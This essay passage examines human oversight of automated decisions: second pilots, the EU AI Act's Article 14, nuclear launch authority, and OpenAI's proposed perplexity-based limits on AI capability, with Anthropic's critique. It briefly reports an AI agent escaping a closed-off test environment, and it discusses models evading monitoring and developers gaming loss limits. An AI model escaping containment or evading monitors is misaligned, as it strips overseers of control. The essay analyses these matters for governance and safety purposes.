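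The profit from removing that pilot may also be smaller than it seems. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Manufacturers may be hoping for that change, or for flights with one pilot from start to finish, which would save much more.

The second pilot still makes flights safer, so aviation doesn't yet show that a law can keep a human in place once they have become useless. EASA has said what evidence might change its position. If tests of a future cockpit produced that evidence, the same process that now protects the second pilot could approve removing them.

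That test would measure safety, but pilots do more than keep flights safe. In 2017, pilots in Germany reportedly stopped more than 200 deportations by refusing to carry the passengers. Some may have acted only for safety reasons, but a captain who objects to a deportation can use the same power to veto it on moral grounds. This takes only one captain, so the veto would remain in a single-pilot cockpit and disappear only if no pilot were on board.

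### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to *high-risk* systems. One group of these, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Suppose the freight company uses an AI to rank people who apply to be drivers. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current legal text, which requires the AI's maker to design it so that an overseer can do five things:

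| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that the AI has seen few applicants who trained abroad |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak applicant look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being a good driver |
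| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Interview somebody the AI ranked last |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

The maker can build these measures into the system or specify them for the company that uses it. They have to suit the system's risk and autonomy, so they will vary a lot.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A human "on the loop", who watches the rankings and can step in, may be enough. Article 14 probably wouldn't protect the company's dispatcher, because bidding for freight isn't on the high-risk list.

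The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. A company could comply by warning its overseers about the bias and still give them too many applicants to check.

The strictest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's introduction, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified.

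Suppose the system makes 100 false matches and each of two reviewers catches half of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, 25 false matches get past both. But if both look at the same blurred photographs, the second will probably miss many of the false matches the first missed, and close to 50 could get through.

The requirement also has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which can arrest or deport someone because of a false match. They don't need the second reviewer if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

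None of this applies yet to the systems in Annex III. The EU postponed the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the rules start to apply on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

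### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they all depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but that the evidence suggested people mostly couldn't.

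If Green is right, these policies are worse than useless. An agency that wants to buy a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every result. The official then misses most of the errors, the agency keeps using the algorithm, and the official takes the blame when someone is harmed. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

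Supporters of oversight say it can reduce bias and error and make a particular person accountable. *Better together*, a 2025 article by Ana Maria Corrêa and colleagues, sets out both claims. Green disputes that oversight reduces bias and error, and making the overseer accountable could turn that person into a liability sponge.

The AI Act sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight. The oversight requirement, Article 14, is aimed particularly at the risks that remain once a system has met the others. A company therefore can't lawfully use an overseer as an excuse for a bad system. Removing the overseer could also make things worse. In Michigan's unemployment scandal, the software's fraud accusations were wrong far more often when nobody had reviewed them.

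This reply argues against abolishing oversight, but Green isn't quite proposing that. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. The Michigan case also supports him, since the reviewers still let through a great many false accusations. EASA already requires something similar of aircraft manufacturers, who must produce the evidence first.

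### Tested pilots and untested overseers

The AI Act requires companies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how to prove that overseers have them.

| | Airline pilot | Overseer of a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Licence, plus approval for the type of aircraft | No licence or exam |
| Later tests | Regular simulator checks, usually every six months in Europe | None specified |
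| Fitness | Regular medical examinations | No medical requirement |
| Who judges | Authorised examiners | Mainly the employer |

Specialists who spoke to the privacy professionals' association IAPP for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly say that oversight works only if the overseer has enough "AI literacy, training and authority". But the 2026 changes weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU made the change to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones.

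An examiner can make an engine fail in a simulator and see what the pilot does. A company could test its overseers similarly, by slipping 20 bad rankings into a week's work and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way. Without such a test, neither the company nor a regulator knows whether the overseers' veto works in practice.

Tests don't make people infallible. In 2009 an Air France jet lost its speed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. Two qualified co-pilots let the plane stall. The captain came back from his rest about a minute and a half later but couldn't work out what was wrong in time, and all 228 people on board died. The co-pilots had never trained for that failure at high altitude. Regulators were later able to add such situations to pilots' training because a system of training and testing already existed.

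### Making authors explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test people's understanding directly. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* points out that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem. For the 2027 conference, the organisers let authors and reviewers use AI but limited each author to five submissions. They also made the papers public with the authors' names.

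STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

The limit hasn't kept the numbers down. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 has 1,665 (STOC). The videos are a better idea, but an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and reviewers don't have to watch them. Answers to a few live questions would be harder to fake, though with 1,665 papers the reviewers might not have time to ask any.

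## Nuclear launch: rivals that agreed to keep a human decision

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed state still has people decide whether to launch, even though these states are bitter rivals and a leader might have only minutes to respond to an attack. Regulators can ground an airline that flies with one pilot, but nobody has that kind of power over a nuclear-armed state that hands its launch decision to a computer.

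### The minutes available

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Missiles in silos can't move, so a country may want to fire them before the incoming warheads arrive, a policy known as *launch on warning*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose it takes eight minutes to detect and assess an attack and reach the president, and another ten to send the order and launch the missiles. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If they take 15, the country's missiles will be destroyed in their silos however fast the president decides. A computer that assessed the attack and ordered the launch within seconds could still get them launched in time, so the case for removing the human looks strong.

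### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had never been certain.

He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

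Simple arithmetic supports his scepticism. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, and the satellites would certainly detect one but also raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000. False alarms are then 100 times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. Someone who treated a second alarm from the same satellites as independent evidence would conclude that an attack was 99% likely. The Patriot command centre may have made this kind of mistake with its two reports in 2003, and the five launches that Petrov saw all came from the same error.

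Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack, so it is too strong to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His contribution was mostly competence, since he correctly judged that the computer was wrong. A less sceptical officer on that shift might have reported the warning as real.

Counting missiles doesn't always reveal a false alarm. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers ruled it out by checking the satellites and radars directly.

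### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter on duty in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Outsiders know about the system largely from former Soviet officials, including Valery Yarynich, a missile officer whose account the journalist David Hoffman tells in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In a crisis, the leadership could switch Perimeter on. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If the sensors detected explosions and the General Staff didn't respond, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

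According to Hoffman, the Soviets also considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, and rejected it. One argument for automation was that the officers might refuse to retaliate once the leaders were dead, because retaliation would kill millions of people and save nobody. An enemy who expected them to refuse would have less to fear from attacking first. The Soviets accepted that risk and kept a human veto at the moment when using it would make the most moral sense.

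Perimeter also reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow a real attack could wait to see whether an alarm was false. Automating more of the retaliation process therefore gave people more time to judge a warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't check whether the officers still have the same role.

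### What governments have promised

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

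| Country | Public position | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy and joint statement with Britain and France, 2022; statement with China, 2024 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint statement with the United States, 2022 | The same |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
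| Russia | No equivalent pledge publicly known | Not stated |

Petrov's job was to inform the people who would decide. The 2022 wording seems to protect that job as well as the final decision, because it includes the word "informing". But under the US–China statement, software could replace every officer in his position as long as a person still gave the final order. Britain separately promised in 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

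In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match the Western declarations, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. China did so six months later.

In December 2024 Congress put a version of the American position into law through the annual defence act, which made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy carries no penalty. The Senate committee's draft defence bill of 2026 would go further by barring AI from deciding to launch.

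Otherwise, little has changed since 2024. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) called China's statement a valuable first step but said much work remained. In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) noted that governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but haven't formally committed to renouncing one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

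Other countries can check very little of this. Satellites can photograph silos and submarine bases, and spies or defectors may reveal how a command system works. But no inspector can visit a command bunker to confirm that its software requires a person's approval to launch, and even if one could, the government could change the software afterward. The terms are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity on what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop".

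### Why speed matters less

A promise that nobody can check would do little to restrain a country that gained much by breaking it. Sullivan said that neither country had seemed about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden and Xi's statement therefore recorded what both countries were already doing. It is good evidence that there was little pressure to remove the human, but only weakly supports the idea that agreements can restrain rivals.

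Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the benefit of launching before the warheads arrive if it is, and *L* the harm from launching if it isn't. Launching on warning makes sense only if *pD* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed

*L*/(*L* + *D*)

If *L* is 99 times *D*, a leader needs to be more than 99% sure. The larger powers keep *D* small by putting missiles on submarines at sea, which an attacker can't easily find. A country that can still destroy its attacker after losing its silos gains little by saving them. If better submarines halve *D*, the leader needs to be about 99.5% sure.

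*L* is enormous because a country that launches by mistake will probably suffer retaliation and may lose its own cities. A freight company that dismisses its dispatcher, by contrast, can leave most of the harm to others.

Requiring a human decision is also a small burden, because a nuclear state may go decades without having to decide on a launch. Removing the president from the decision would save minutes in an emergency that may never happen. A stock exchange, by contrast, would need thousands of people to approve its trades.

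With these incentives, a country does better to keep a human in the launch decision even if its rival doesn't. That makes cooperation easier than in either of the two games between rivals. An automated Russian system might make an American president more afraid of a Russian mistake, but automating the American arsenal would add a second source of mistakes.

The incentives are different for a country that has few missiles and whose leaders an enemy might kill in the first strike. North Korea passed a law in 2022 requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may mean standing orders to officers rather than a launch by computer. New sensors or AI that could find submarines at sea would also raise *D* for the larger powers.

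### How a president could lose the decision

A president may keep the final decision but depend on AI for everything relevant to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that an algorithm could give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that omits the more creative ones. Automation bias would then make it hard for them to question the menu. The association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

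A president would be less able than Petrov to question the machine's warning. Petrov knew the satellite system and could consult the radar operators. A president might see only a summary giving a 99% chance of attack, without knowing that the figure is based on counting the same faulty satellite twice. In the 12-minute example, a ten-minute briefing on the response options would leave two minutes to ask whether the attack was real.

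But AI could also make the veto more useful. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles or recognise a faulty sensor. Such software might have caught the 1983 error. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that an AI may lack. Petrov used such context when he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles.

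It is unclear how far this has gone. Scharre and Depp write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues on uses such as protecting command networks from cyberattack. By September, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that integration had begun before the necessary safeguards existed. Neither shows that a president's veto already exists in name only.

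The most direct remedy is to give the president more time. The Arms Control Association urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president who intends to wait until warheads have landed doesn't have to trust a warning, though waiting means accepting the loss of the silos.

None of this protects against a president who wants to start a nuclear war. In the United States the president alone can order a launch, and the other human vetoes belong to the officers who pass on the order and carry it out. Automating their jobs would remove those vetoes while leaving a human in control of the decision.

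### Could AI developers agree on limits?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement among AI developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

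This is meant to keep AI within what people can still oversee, so that their veto stays real, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

They say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that it paused work on its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed-off test environment. That is why they want shared rules. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

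They suggest using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The suggestion comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called *loss*.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it after a model's first stage of training, on large amounts of text. It therefore misses what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's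 figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit covered only the first stage, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

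Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more direct measures of the danger, but they would be harder to agree on than a single number.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share some of these worries but still favour a perplexity limit as a start. They give an extreme example of gaming, in which a developer trains a model never to use the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, though the model may be as capable as ever. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

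Checking would be difficult even with auditors inside a company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access like that of its internal risk teams. But when the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Competition therefore makes it harder to publish the evidence that rivals would need to trust each other.

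Nuclear states can tolerate poor verification because they have little to gain by cheating, but AI developers have much more to gain. A company that secretly exceeds a limit could sell a better product and use the model to build a stronger one. It also makes choices about training and research every day, so it can cheat gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single unmistakable act. An AI agreement would also have to cover every capable developer in several countries, including newcomers.

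A developer that lost control of its AI could suffer along with everyone else, as could a leader who started a nuclear war. Altman and Brockman's statement suggests they take this risk seriously. But a leader knows roughly what a nuclear war would do, while a developer can tell itself that the next model will probably be safe.

Developers may also have a rough equivalent of missiles that survive a first strike. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit prevented their use, so a company that broke the limit could advance very quickly. The companies that had obeyed could use their own unused methods to catch up, which would make cheating less rewarding. But they would have to discover the breach before the cheater's new model had helped build its successor.
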